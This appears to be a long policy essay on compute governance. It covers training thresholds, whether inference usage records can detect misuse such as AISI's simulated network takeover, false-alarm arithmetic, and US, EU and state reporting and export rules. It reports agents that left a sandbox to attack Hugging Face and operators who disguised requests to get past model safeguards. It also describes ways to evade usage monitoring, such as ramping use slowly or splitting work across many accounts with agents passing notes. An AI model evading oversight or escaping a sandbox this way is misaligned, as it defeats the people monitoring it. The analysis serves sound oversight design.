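| April 2025 (estimate) | Kumar and Manning | About 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Not given here | About 30 (scenarios from 10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (90% interval 45 to 148) |
| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Not given here | 235 (scenarios from 61 to 528) |

Both forecasts leave out lesser-known models and don't count fine-tuned versions separately, so an authority might receive more reports than these figures suggest. It might also receive fewer, because some of the models will be available only in other countries.

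A government could keep the number of reported models manageable by raising the threshold as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning's central forecast is that 14 to 16 models a year would be covered until 2028 if the government required reports on every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest run so far. Hooker similarly suggests adjusting the threshold automatically to the models released each year.

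The drawback of a rising threshold is that new models with a given capability can fall below it sooner. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in the largest training run, at ten times the threshold. If the largest run and the threshold both grow fourfold a year, while the compute needed for the capability falls threefold, new models with that capability could go unreported after about 11 months. With a fixed threshold, it would take about 25 months. A rising threshold would give the authority a steadier workload but less information about developers behind the leaders.

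### A first filter

Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker that compute thresholds should serve as a first filter to pick out the few models worth examining, not as a measure of danger. Tests and a fuller risk assessment would then determine which safeguards the developer needs. EU law already treats large online platforms this way. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it creates, although having many users doesn't make it harmful.

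Compute suits this purpose partly because developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model whose capabilities could be tested. They can do this because large training runs are expensive and so are planned carefully. An early report gives officials time to ask how the developer will protect the model from theft and what tests it plans to run.

This is a fairly convincing defence of reporting. If a large model turns out to be harmless, the developer has lost some time on paperwork and testing, and the government can drop any precautions that proved unnecessary. Dangerous models that never reach the threshold are a more serious problem, because the filter gives officials no reason to examine them. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other criteria, such as test results or the number of users, while Hooker would use an index of several measures. Either might catch more of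 these models, but test results and user numbers usually become available only after training, too late for an early warning.

In the hospital case, a register of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations might give the agency a list of a few dozen models and their developers. If officials had received the reports before training, they could have asked for tests of each model's hacking abilities. If one had been good at finding flaws in hospital software, they could have warned hospitals months before the attack. After the attack, they could ask each developer whether its model could have written the attack code and whether its logs contained anything similar.

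The register would not show which model the intruders used, or whether that model was registered. They could have used a small distilled model, or fine-tuned an open-weight one on a few rented chips. Even if they used a registered model, its training might have ended a year before the attack, and the developer's report would contain nothing about who had used it since.

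## Can the compute spent running a model reveal harmful use?

The agency in the hospital case wants to know who ran a model against nine networks that weekend. A register of training runs can't show that, but records of inference might. It depends on whether the harmful use needs much compute, whether its pattern differs from that of lawful use, and whether anyone who would have to report it sees it.

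How much compute a use of AI takes, whether outsiders can see it, and whether it does harm are separate questions. A government that reads its citizens' messages with a language model uses an enormous amount of compute, but if it owns the chips, no outsider has a record. A software company may run thousands of agents without harming anyone, and its cloud provider can see that use.

### The compute in a simulated attack

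Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps to take it over, starting with finding out what is on the network. AISI estimates that all 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete them all, which it did in three of ten attempts. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

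AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens. As McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, explain, this limit covers everything the model reads as well as its reasoning and its output. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, so the 100 billion active parameters in this estimate are a guess:

100 million tokens × 2 × 100 billion active parameters = 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations

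An H100 working at 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak speed would take about 14 hours to do this. A model that size would not fit in a single H100's memory, so an attacker would probably use several at once. Eight would finish in under two hours.

Every number in the estimate is uncertain. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value used | Alternative | H100-hours with the alternative |
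|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million, AISI's limit | 30 million | 4 |
| Active parameters | 100 billion (a guess) | 400 billion | 56 |
| Operations per token | 2 per active parameter | The same, plus the work of looking back over earlier text | 23 |
| Reuse of stored results | None | Nine tenths of the tokens | 1.4 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 10% | 56 |

The figure of 30 million tokens comes from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which reports that no model finished The Last Ones on a smaller budget. A utilisation of 10 per cent may be more realistic than 40 per cent, because a chip that generates text one token at a time spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

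The rule of two operations per parameter also leaves out the work a model does, for each new token, to look back over the text it already has in view. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) puts this extra work at 2 × layers × attention width × tokens in view. (Layers are the model's successive stages of processing, and attention width is how many numbers it uses at each stage to combine information from earlier text.) Assuming 100 layers, a width of 10,000 and 65,000 tokens in view, the extra work is 1.3 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token, on top of the 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> counted by the rule.

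Reusing stored results has the opposite effect, especially for agents. An agent usually resends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so the same text can count towards the limit hundreds of times.

The attack is also cheap. In earlier tests on narrower cyber tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, attempts cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*.

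A real attack might take more compute, because The Last Ones has no defenders and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. Under the original assumptions, one full attempt on each of the nine hospitals would take 126 H100-hours, or eight chips for about 16 hours. If only three in ten attempts succeeded, nine successes would take about 30 attempts and 420 H100-hours, slightly more than the 384 on the imagined attackers' weekend bill. A cloud provider could still easily rent out that much without noticing anything odd.

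### Comparison with ordinary customers

Some employees of technology companies use far more tokens at work than a full attempt at AISI's attack requires. Meta's staff used over 60 trillion tokens in one 30-day period, according to Fortune (2026), enough for 600,000 full attempts. The heaviest user there used 281 billion in that period, enough for about 94 attempts a day. OpenAI's heaviest user used 210 billion in a single week in March.

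These are extreme cases, and spending figures give a better idea of everyday use. Fortune gives a price of $5 per million tokens for the cheapest version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so 100 million tokens cost $500. OpenAI's researchers each use about $600 worth of tokens a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth, according to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*.

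Microsoft's staff seem to use much less. About 350 of its US employees entered their spending in an internal spreadsheet, the Israeli news site ynet reported in *28 אלף דולר לעובד בחודש*. The median was about $300 per 28 days, and the highest was about $28,000. The employees chose whether to report their spending, so those who did may not be typical of the company. Still, a single attempt at the attack would be easy to notice in the median employee's spending for a month, but not in an OpenAI researcher's for a week.

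Some heavy use serves no useful purpose. Fortune reports that some Meta employees kept agents running for hours to increase their token counts, and ynet describes Microsoft employees sending pointless requests for the same reason. An observer looking for unexplained heavy use would find these employees first.

### Hacking and programming look alike

Since volume alone is a poor guide, an observer might look for a pattern peculiar to hacking. AISI compared 78 of its own hacking tasks with 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. For each task, it used the lowest token count from any agent's successful attempt. In both fields, a task that would take a skilled person ten times as long took an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. Agents needed thousands of tokens for work that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work, and billions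 for a week's work.

A token count might therefore give an observer an idea of how long the job would have taken a person, though only a rough one because there was a lot of variation around the trend. It would not show whether the job was breaking into a network or repairing one.

The token limits that McFadyen and colleagues set for their tests support a similar conclusion. They allowed 10 million or 30 million tokens for a software task, depending on the benchmark, and 50 million or 100 million for a cyber task. The cyber limits are higher, but a programmer who gives an agent a few hard tasks in an afternoon could use as many tokens as one attack. AISI also mentions a test in which a model used up to a billion tokens, ten times the limit for The Last Ones, to rebuild existing software.

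How long a customer keeps spending might be more informative. On one set of software tasks, raising the limit from about 16 million tokens to 30 million increased success by only 0.3 percentage points, while on the cyber tasks most models were still improving at the highest limit. Somebody who keeps an agent on one problem for a very long time could be looking for a way into a network. They could also be doing mathematics, where raising the limit from one million tokens to ten million added almost 12 points on average. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, programming and mathematics, and programming and mathematics are usually harmless.

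Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), of Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, are similarly doubtful in *Position*. The paper is about how users can make an AI system more capable without improving the underlying model, by letting it compute for longer, connecting it to tools and other agents, or giving it restricted data. Developers can't anticipate all of these when they test a model, so the paper considers monitoring by cloud providers as a supplement.

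Goemans and colleagues think that providers could in principle watch for unusual inference use to detect misuse that benefits from a lot of computation, such as searching code for security flaws. But they are unsure whether such misuse takes enough compute to stand out to a cloud provider, and whether it would continue to. This is a judgement rather than an experimental result, though the token counts from Meta and OpenAI support it. Some of the paper's authors work for Google, which sells cloud computing and so would have to do this monitoring.

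Better tools can weaken the signal further. Writing software to coordinate a group of agents takes skill and some compute for testing, but once someone publishes a good design, others can copy it freely. Attackers who copy it may fail fewer times before succeeding, and so use less compute that an observer might notice.

### Small and large harmful uses

Other harmful uses require anything from a few seconds of one chip's time to thousands of chips. The token counts below are illustrative assumptions, except in the last row, which averages Meta's reported use over 30 days. The assumptions for all rows are again 100 billion active parameters, 40 per cent utilisation and no caching.

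| Use | Tokens | Operations | H100 time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a script for a fraudulent phone call | 10,000 | 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 5 seconds |
| One attempt at AISI's simulated attack | 100 million | 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 14 hours |
| A million personalised scam messages | 1 billion | 2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 140 hours |
| 1,000 agents searching software for flaws, for a day | 100 billion | 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> | About 590 chips all day |
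| Reading the messages of 100 million people, for a day | 1 trillion | 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 5,900 chips all day |
| Meta's staff at work, for a day | 2 trillion | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | About 11,700 chips all day |

No plausible reporting rule would detect the fraud script. Such rules would also miss sexual deepfakes, because people can make them on a home computer with a good graphics card. For these harms, the answer to the first question is no, so the other two hardly matter.

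Mass fraud and influence operations need more compute, but even writing a million messages takes only ten times as much as one attempt at the network attack. A criminal could also use a much smaller model, since scam messages don't need to be very good. A model with 8 billion parameters instead of 100 billion could write the million messages in about 11 hours on one chip. A marketing service might send that many messages every day.

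Compute reports look more useful for the largest operations. A customer that keeps 590 H100s busy all day is worth a provider's attention, and such customers are far rarer than people with a chatbot account. If an unknown company with no website rents that many chips, a provider has a good reason to ask what they are for. But a security firm looking for flaws so that software makers can fix them would produce the same record as a criminal group, so the provider would have to rely on what it knows about the customer to tell the two apart.

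Surveillance on this scale would probably be the easiest use to detect but the least likely to appear in a report, because a state would tend to run it on its own chips or with a friendly provider. A foreign government might learn about the data centre but would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

### Two known attacks

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July would have been hard to find from usage records. OpenAI hasn't published a token count that allows a direct calculation of their total use. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents had used AISI's full limit of 100 million tokens, together they would have used 120 billion. OpenAI's heaviest user used considerably more than that in one week in March.

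The pattern of compute use would not have helped much either, because OpenAI expected agents in a hacking test to be busy. The number of chip-hours would be much the same whether an agent attacked a practice target or a real one. Records of network traffic could have revealed that the agents had left the sandbox.

Usage records might have helped after the attack, while Hugging Face did not yet know whose agents were responsible. If developers and providers had already reported large groups of agents running on 11–13 July, an authority could have asked each company that filed a report, probably including OpenAI, to check its logs. But even without such reports, the authority could just as easily have asked the few leading developers. The records would be more useful if the agents belonged to a company that nobody suspected.

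The spies in the GTG-1002 campaign used Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could see each account's requests. Suppose they used 100 million tokens on each of about 30 targets, or about 3 billion in total. If the agents of Meta's heaviest user run around the clock, they use more than that every eight hours, on average. Programming agents also routinely send several requests per second, which is faster than a person could type.

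A cloud company that rented chips to Anthropic would have seen even less, because its records would show Anthropic as the customer, with the spies' requests mixed in with everyone else's. In that campaign, only Anthropic's usage records for each account might have singled out the spies.

### Ten harmful users among 100,000

As with the classifier for AI-written emails, most alarms will be false if misuse is rare. Suppose 100,000 customers use a lot of inference and 10 of them are doing something harmful. A monitoring system flags 80 per cent of the harmful ones and 1 per cent of the rest. It finds 8 harmful users:

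10 × 0.80 = 8

It also flags about 1,000 innocent ones:

99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Fewer than one in a hundred alerts is correct. An investigator who spent a working day on each alert would need more than four years to find the eight correct ones.

These error rates are optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had a higher false-alarm rate, even though it only had to separate training from other work. Distinguishing a criminal's inference from a programmer's is probably much harder. For half of the alerts to be correct, the system could flag only about one in 12,500 innocent customers.

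Other information can improve the odds considerably. The table adds three kinds, again with invented figures.

| What the authority uses | Customers checked | Harmful ones among them | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage signal alone | 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 1,000 | 0.8% |
| Usage signal, leaving out well-known customers | 10,000 | 9 | 7 | 100 | 7% |
| Usage signal and a sudden jump in use | 100,000 | 10 | 4 | 50 | 7% |
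| Usage signal and a jump, leaving out well-known customers | 10,000 | 9 | 3 or 4 | 5 | 42% |
| Usage signal and a lead from the victim | 200 | 1 | 0.8 on average | 2 | 29% |

In the second row, providers have checked who their customers are and found that 90,000 are established organisations with an obvious reason for heavy use, including only one of the ten harmful users. Excluding this group from monitoring cuts false alarms by nine tenths, but it also misses that harmful user, who might be an employee with a stolen password or an agent exceeding its authority. OpenAI would certainly count as an established organisation, so this approach would have missed the Hugging Face attack.

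The third row assumes that half of the harmful users suddenly increase their use, compared with 5 per cent of the innocent customers who triggered the first alarm. Requiring both signs removes most of the false alarms, but also half of the correct ones. An attacker who knows the rule can evade it fairly easily by increasing use slowly or buying an account that is already busy, while start-ups often grow suddenly for good reasons.

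The last row is closest to the hospital case. Traces in the hospitals' systems point to one provider and a few hours on Saturday night, when 200 customers were running models heavily. The usage signal then has an 80 per cent chance of flagging the attacker, and it also flags about two innocent customers. Investigators could look into all three by Monday. Most of the improvement comes from the hospitals' evidence, which narrows the search from 100,000 customers to 200. That narrowing depends on the usage records, because without them nobody could tell which customers were active at the time.

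All of this assumes that the attacker appears in the records as one heavy user. Someone who spreads 100 million tokens over 100 accounts uses only a million in each, and might not be among the 100,000. The agents would have to pass notes between accounts, much like the notes Claude kept for GTG-1002.

### More computation for each answer

Users can often get better results from the same model by letting it reason for longer or try again. This is called inference scaling, and it affects compute reports in two ways.

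One reason for hope is that the most difficult attacks should take the most compute. AISI ran tests in parallel with the security company Irregular and reports that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same amount. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks that take a person about two hours, succeeding four times out of five. With 50 million, they could do the same for tasks that take a person about 14 hours. An attacker who wants to do more damage therefore has a reason to use more compute, which leaves a larger trace.

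But a threshold that catches such an attacker today may soon stop working. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models use fewer output tokens on the hacking tasks they can solve, so the same attack becomes harder to detect from token use. Ordinary use is also growing. A threshold in dollars would become outdated even faster, because token prices are falling. According to an index cited by ITPro, the price of a million tokens fell from over $2 in June 2026 to 99 cents on 5 September.

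The other consequence is that extra inference can help a model below a training threshold match one above it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) estimates from published test scores that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs "roughly 1.4" orders of magnitude more inference compute, or about 25 times as much, to perform as well. The token counts in the paper's example imply a smaller increase. On a set of difficult science questions, models trained with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that models trained with 10<sup>25</sup> reached with 111,300, which is about 14 times as many. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of 10 to 100 times.

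If an attacker needed 14 times as many tokens to compensate for a much weaker model, one attempt at The Last Ones would take 1.4 billion tokens. Meta's heaviest user uses that many in under four hours, so even this attacker might not stand out.

The substitution has limits, though. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens, and that models trained with more compute did better at every level of inference. On a test of scientific programming, the larger of two related models gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller one. An attacker with a weak model may therefore be unable to complete a hard attack, however many tokens they use. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds are still useful. But most of the tests in that analysis are questions with short answers, and AISI's hacking results had often not levelled off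 even at much higher token limits.

### Proposals to count inference

Lawmakers have so far paid little attention to the compute spent running models. Ansari points out that the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and the withdrawn US order impose no duty based on inference. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, discusses two ways to include it. Whether a law covers a model could depend on all the compute used to develop and run it. Alternatively, cloud providers could watch for customers whose inference compute exceeds the model's training compute by some margin, and report them to a regulator unless the use was authorised or the customer was trusted.

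Arithmetic suggests the second rule would catch the wrong people. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters took 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. One attempt at The Last Ones takes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, so an attacker would need 500,000 attempts to reach the training total. If Meta's staff all used that model and nothing came from a cache, they would use 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in a month, which is more than the training total. Meta would presumably qualify as a trusted customer, so the provider would report nobody.

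A much lower threshold would catch more attackers, but also a very large number of programmers. Caputo acknowledges that dangerous uses might not take enough compute for anyone to distinguish them from safe ones. The regulator would also have to learn something about what the customer was doing, which is more intrusive than asking whether somebody is training a large model.

A rule of this kind might work better for identifying which organisations can run thousands of agents at once, much as a register of training runs shows who is making powerful models. An authority could then check how those organisations supervise their agents before anything goes wrong. Customer checks would also be easier for this small group. Ansari notes that checks designed for training deal with a few identifiable customers and long jobs, while inference consists of huge numbers of small requests, many sent by other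 programs.

### Reading the requests instead

A model host can look at customers' requests for evidence of harmful use that token counts don't contain. If a customer asks for code to exploit a flaw in a hospital's login page, the host has reason for concern after a few thousand tokens, perhaps before the attack has succeeded. This also works for harmful uses that need very little compute, such as writing a fraud script.

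Content can also be misleading. The GTG-1002 operators disguised their requests, and a few of their intrusions succeeded before Anthropic closed their accounts. Investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards on all four platforms they tested. Neither case provides a detection rate for the table of alerts.

Checking content also produces false alarms, but a host can resolve them with less work. When a classifier flags a request, software or an employee can read the surrounding conversation and may be able to dismiss the alert in minutes. A usage record contains nothing further to examine, so somebody has to contact the customer or open an inquiry.

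| | Usage records | Content of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Small harms, such as a fraud script | Not visible | Visible to the host |
| A network attack | Looks like programming | Often recognisable, unless the attacker disguises it |
| Thousands of agents working together | Visible as heavy use | Visible, but perhaps only as many harmless-looking pieces |
| A model running on rented chips | Chip-hours only | Not visible to the provider |
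| A model running on the attacker's own chips | Not visible to outsiders | Not visible to outsiders |
| Following up an alert | Requires asking the customer | The host can read more of the conversation |

Goemans and colleagues suggest using classifiers and compute data together. If a classifier detects possibly dangerous content and the same account's compute use suddenly increases, the provider might be justified in inspecting a small part of the raw logs. It would not inspect them if the activity fitted a verified customer's known business. The provider would have to keep and inspect logs only when a very precise classifier had raised an alarm, so most customers' requests would stay private. They say that nobody has yet investigated in depth whether this is commercially, technically and legally feasible.

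The two can be combined only where a provider can read the requests. For customers who rent chips and run their own models, Goemans and colleagues think checking content might require advances in confidential computing. If the hospital attackers worked that way, the provider would have their chip-hours and whatever name they gave at sign-up. The agency would have to match those chip-hours against the times in the hospitals' logs.

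## What compute reporting has been required or proposed, and whom does it cover?

The agency would have to get the chip-hours from the provider before it could match them against the hospitals' logs. No law or proposal described here would have required the provider to report a weekend rental of eight H100s. Governments have mostly asked about much larger amounts of compute, and for other reasons. They wanted to learn who was training powerful models, keep rival states away from advanced chips, or plan electricity supply. One unfinished US proposal would, however, have required the provider to verify the identity of foreign customers.

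### The US order of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the US Department of Commerce to collect the reports. The order required developers and cluster owners to report under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from companies for national defence.

A developer had to report if it was training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations or intended to. The report covered the training, who held the model's weights, and how the company protected both from theft. It also included the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The order required this information on a continuing basis but set no fixed dates for reporting.

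Owners of large clusters had to report the clusters' location and capacity. The provisional threshold of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second applied to machines in one data centre with very fast connections between them. That is about 101,000 H100s at the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, or half as many at its 8-bit speed. The order didn't specify a number format, so a company with 70,000 H100s could not have been sure whether it had to report.

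### Checks on foreign cloud customers

On 29 January 2024 the department proposed a rule for US cloud firms with foreign customers. The government was originally concerned that foreign hackers could rent American servers, use them for an attack and move on before investigators identified them.

Cloud firms would therefore have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. They would have had to record each customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, and keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. They would also have had to certify their procedures to the department every year. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had the same duties.

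A separate part of the proposal would have given cloud firms 15 days to report any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have included the customer's name, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the protection for the weights. The department intended to define such models more precisely later. Until then, a model met the executive order's test if it was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a cluster that met the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold.

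The AI reports would not have helped the agency in the hospital case, because the attackers did not train anything on that scale. The identity checks might have helped, because they applied to foreign customers regardless of how much compute they rented. The provider would have had a verified name to go with the chip-hours. But American customers would not have been checked, and a criminal might still have used someone else's identity.

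The department had not finalised the rule when President Trump rescinded Biden's order. The identity checks were also based on an order Trump signed in January 2021, so the department could probably revive them without a new order on AI.

### Quarterly reports from developers

In September 2024 the department proposed replacing the open-ended reporting duties on developers and cluster owners with a regular schedule. It had tested the questions in a pilot survey earlier that year.

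Every quarter, a US company would have told the department whether it was training a model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations or acquiring a cluster above 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, or planned to do either within six months. The department would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. The department thought no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time.

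This timetable would have worked quite well for early warning, since officials could have heard about a training run up to six months before it began. But the proposal depended on the same executive order and stalled when Trump rescinded it. The Defense Production Act is still law, but the government's instruction to use it for this purpose has ended.

Another rule from the same period used a compute threshold to control exports. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Department of Commerce that runs export controls. It added a control on the weights of advanced closed models, those whose weights the developers don't publish. According to Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025), the control applied to models trained with 10<sup>26</sup>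 or more operations. Sending the weights abroad would have required a licence, which officials would normally have granted for 18 allied countries and territories and refused elsewhere. In May 2025, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### Egan and Heim's customer checks

The 2024 proposals treated foreign cloud customers and domestic developers separately. Under Egan and Heim's five-step scheme, compute providers would check both.

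1. The government and the industry agree on a threshold high enough to exclude nearly everyone except organisations that could train a frontier model. They revise it as training runs grow and methods improve.
2. When a customer's use would exceed the threshold, the provider verifies who the customer is and who ultimately owns or controls it. Smaller customers notice no change.
3. The provider keeps records of these checks and of the compute the customer uses.
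4. The government tells providers what a high-risk customer looks like, and providers compare their large customers with these profiles.
5. The provider reports customers that match, and the government can have their access suspended.

Suppose an unknown company books 35,000 H100s from a compute provider for 90 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, the chips could perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The provider can work this out from the booking, before the customer has run anything. If the provider can't establish who owns the company, and the government has listed hidden ownership as a sign of high risk, it files a report. For an equally large booking by a well-known developer, the provider would probably only keep a record.

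Reporting only high-risk customers keeps the number of reports small and gives officials a reason to read each one. But the government learns nothing about risks its profiles don't cover.

Egan and Heim present the scheme as a more precise alternative to restricting chip sales. A provider can stop renting out a chip at any time, whereas an exported chip is hard for a government to recall. They also urge the United States to seek similar rules abroad, because checks by American providers would be less useful if customers could get the same compute elsewhere.

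### Training thresholds now in force

The European Union's AI Act sets the clearest duty to report on compute. The developer of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission when training exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> operations, within two weeks of passing that amount or learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model for such risks, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

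The developer also has to document the compute, time and energy used in training, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines let developers estimate compute from either the chips or the model's design, with an error of up to 30 per cent. Two honest developers with nearly identical models close to the threshold could therefore reach different conclusions about whether to notify. The guidelines also count compute used to generate training data. This raises the totals for some distilled models, so a training threshold will miss fewer of them.

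California, New York and Illinois use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only to decide which developers their laws cover. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold, as well as the original training. A covered developer must report certain incidents and publish information about its models, but has no regular duty to tell the state how much compute it used. When a company publishes the documents SB 53 requires for a new frontier model, officials can infer that training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but not whether it took two or twenty times as much.

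Both kinds of law put the reporting duty on developers, who know their total compute even if they rented chips from several providers. Neither gives the government any information about who runs the model afterwards.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The newest US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), concerns who is using the chips. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so companies must comply while the public can still comment and the bureau can still change it. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

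The rule is meant to stop companies from restricted countries, above all China, from using over the internet American chips that they could not lawfully buy. The bureau includes cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons of mass destruction among its reasons, but whether the rule applies depends on who the customer is and how much compute it can use, not on what it does with the compute. A drug company based in China could need permission to do harmless research on chips in Malaysia, while the rule would not cover a criminal from an unrestricted country who rents the same chips to attack hospitals.

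It also covers only data centres outside the United States. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the wording does not cover chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported.

#### When a supplier needs a licence

A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides or will provide restricted companies with more than a set amount of compute. Being aware of a high probability of this counts as knowing. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

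The set amount is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the measure of chip capability in US export controls. It multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. For the H100:

989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

Aggregate TPP is the sum for all the chips in a group, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s:

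12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The choice of number format makes no difference here, which avoids the uncertainty about formats in Biden's cluster threshold. The H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but each number has half as many bits, so the chip's TPP stays the same. Fewer of the newer chips would be enough to reach the threshold. National Law Review estimates 334 for Nvidia's B200 and 223 for its B300.

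#### What 758 chips can do

A cluster of 758 H100s is small by the standards of frontier training. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, it performs about 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second:

758 × 989.5 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>

To reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, it would need:

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

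The cluster would take more than ten years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that time if utilisation stayed the same, but it would still take years. The cluster's peak speed is less than a hundredth of the cluster threshold in Biden's order.

The same chips are far more useful for running a finished model than for training one. Under the earlier assumptions about AISI's simulated attack, they could run about 1,300 attempts a day. The bureau says the rule concerns computing power that can train *or run* advanced models, and a threshold of this size makes more sense for running them. It is still far too high to cover the hospital attackers, whose eight H100s add up to about 127,000 TPP, roughly 1 per cent of the threshold.

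The AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export 26.9 million TPP to each customer every year without a licence, more than twice the new figure. But the old figure limited how many chips a customer could receive in a year, while the new one limits how much computing power restricted companies can use at a time, whether from one data centre or from several linked ones that share work.

#### Checking the customer's customers

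The rule makes chip suppliers responsible for finding out whom a data centre serves. A supplier must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to show it to the bureau. Those checks should establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the bureau presumes the supplier knew about the restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before the sale.

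This gives data centres a commercial reason to keep better records, because a supplier may refuse to sell to a data centre without records. The checks may also have to extend beyond the data centre's direct customers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule can apply when an unrestricted customer uses the compute to train a model for a restricted company, or merely provides a model to one. A data centre might not know about such an arrangement unless it rewrote its contracts to require customers to disclose it.

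If a data centre begins to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies after delivery, the rule treats this as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chips have not moved or changed owner. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that suppliers who don't need a licence at the time of sale must warn the recipient about this requirement.

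These checks resemble Egan and Heim's, with two main differences: they involve the chip supplier as well as the provider, and most of the information stays with the companies unless the bureau asks for it. Licence applications give officials information about proposed arrangements, but the rule doesn't require regular reports on customers or their chip-hours.

#### Monthly reports

The rule requires one regular report, on chip deliveries. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass the chips on to a prohibited user. A supplier does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, but must report these deliveries every month.

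According to National Law Review, a report names the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users. It also gives the chips' export classification, product name, stock number, TPP and quantity, and the date of the transaction. The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so a supplier has very little time to include a delivery made on the last day of the month.

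An official could learn from such a report that an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia had received 5,000 chips in March, but not who rented them in April. The reports cover deliveries to companies with American headquarters, which the rule treats as less risky than other buyers in those countries. Officials would learn about the other buyers from licence applications.

The bureau can add countries to the list. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chips for the United Arab Emirates also need a licence, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved organisations.

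#### Exemptions and transition

The main exemption from the remote-access control is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to rank or suggest products and posts. A restricted company can use any amount of compute for this purpose if it uses that access for nothing else and the arrangement is reported to the bureau. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that the exporter makes this report and that the exemption excludes any system that generates new content. An online shop based in China could therefore rank its products on a large foreign cluster but not run a shopping chatbot there.

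This is one of the few compute rules that depend on the kind of work, and it will be hard to verify from usage records alone. The classification experiments described earlier did not test whether software could distinguish a recommender from a language model answering requests.

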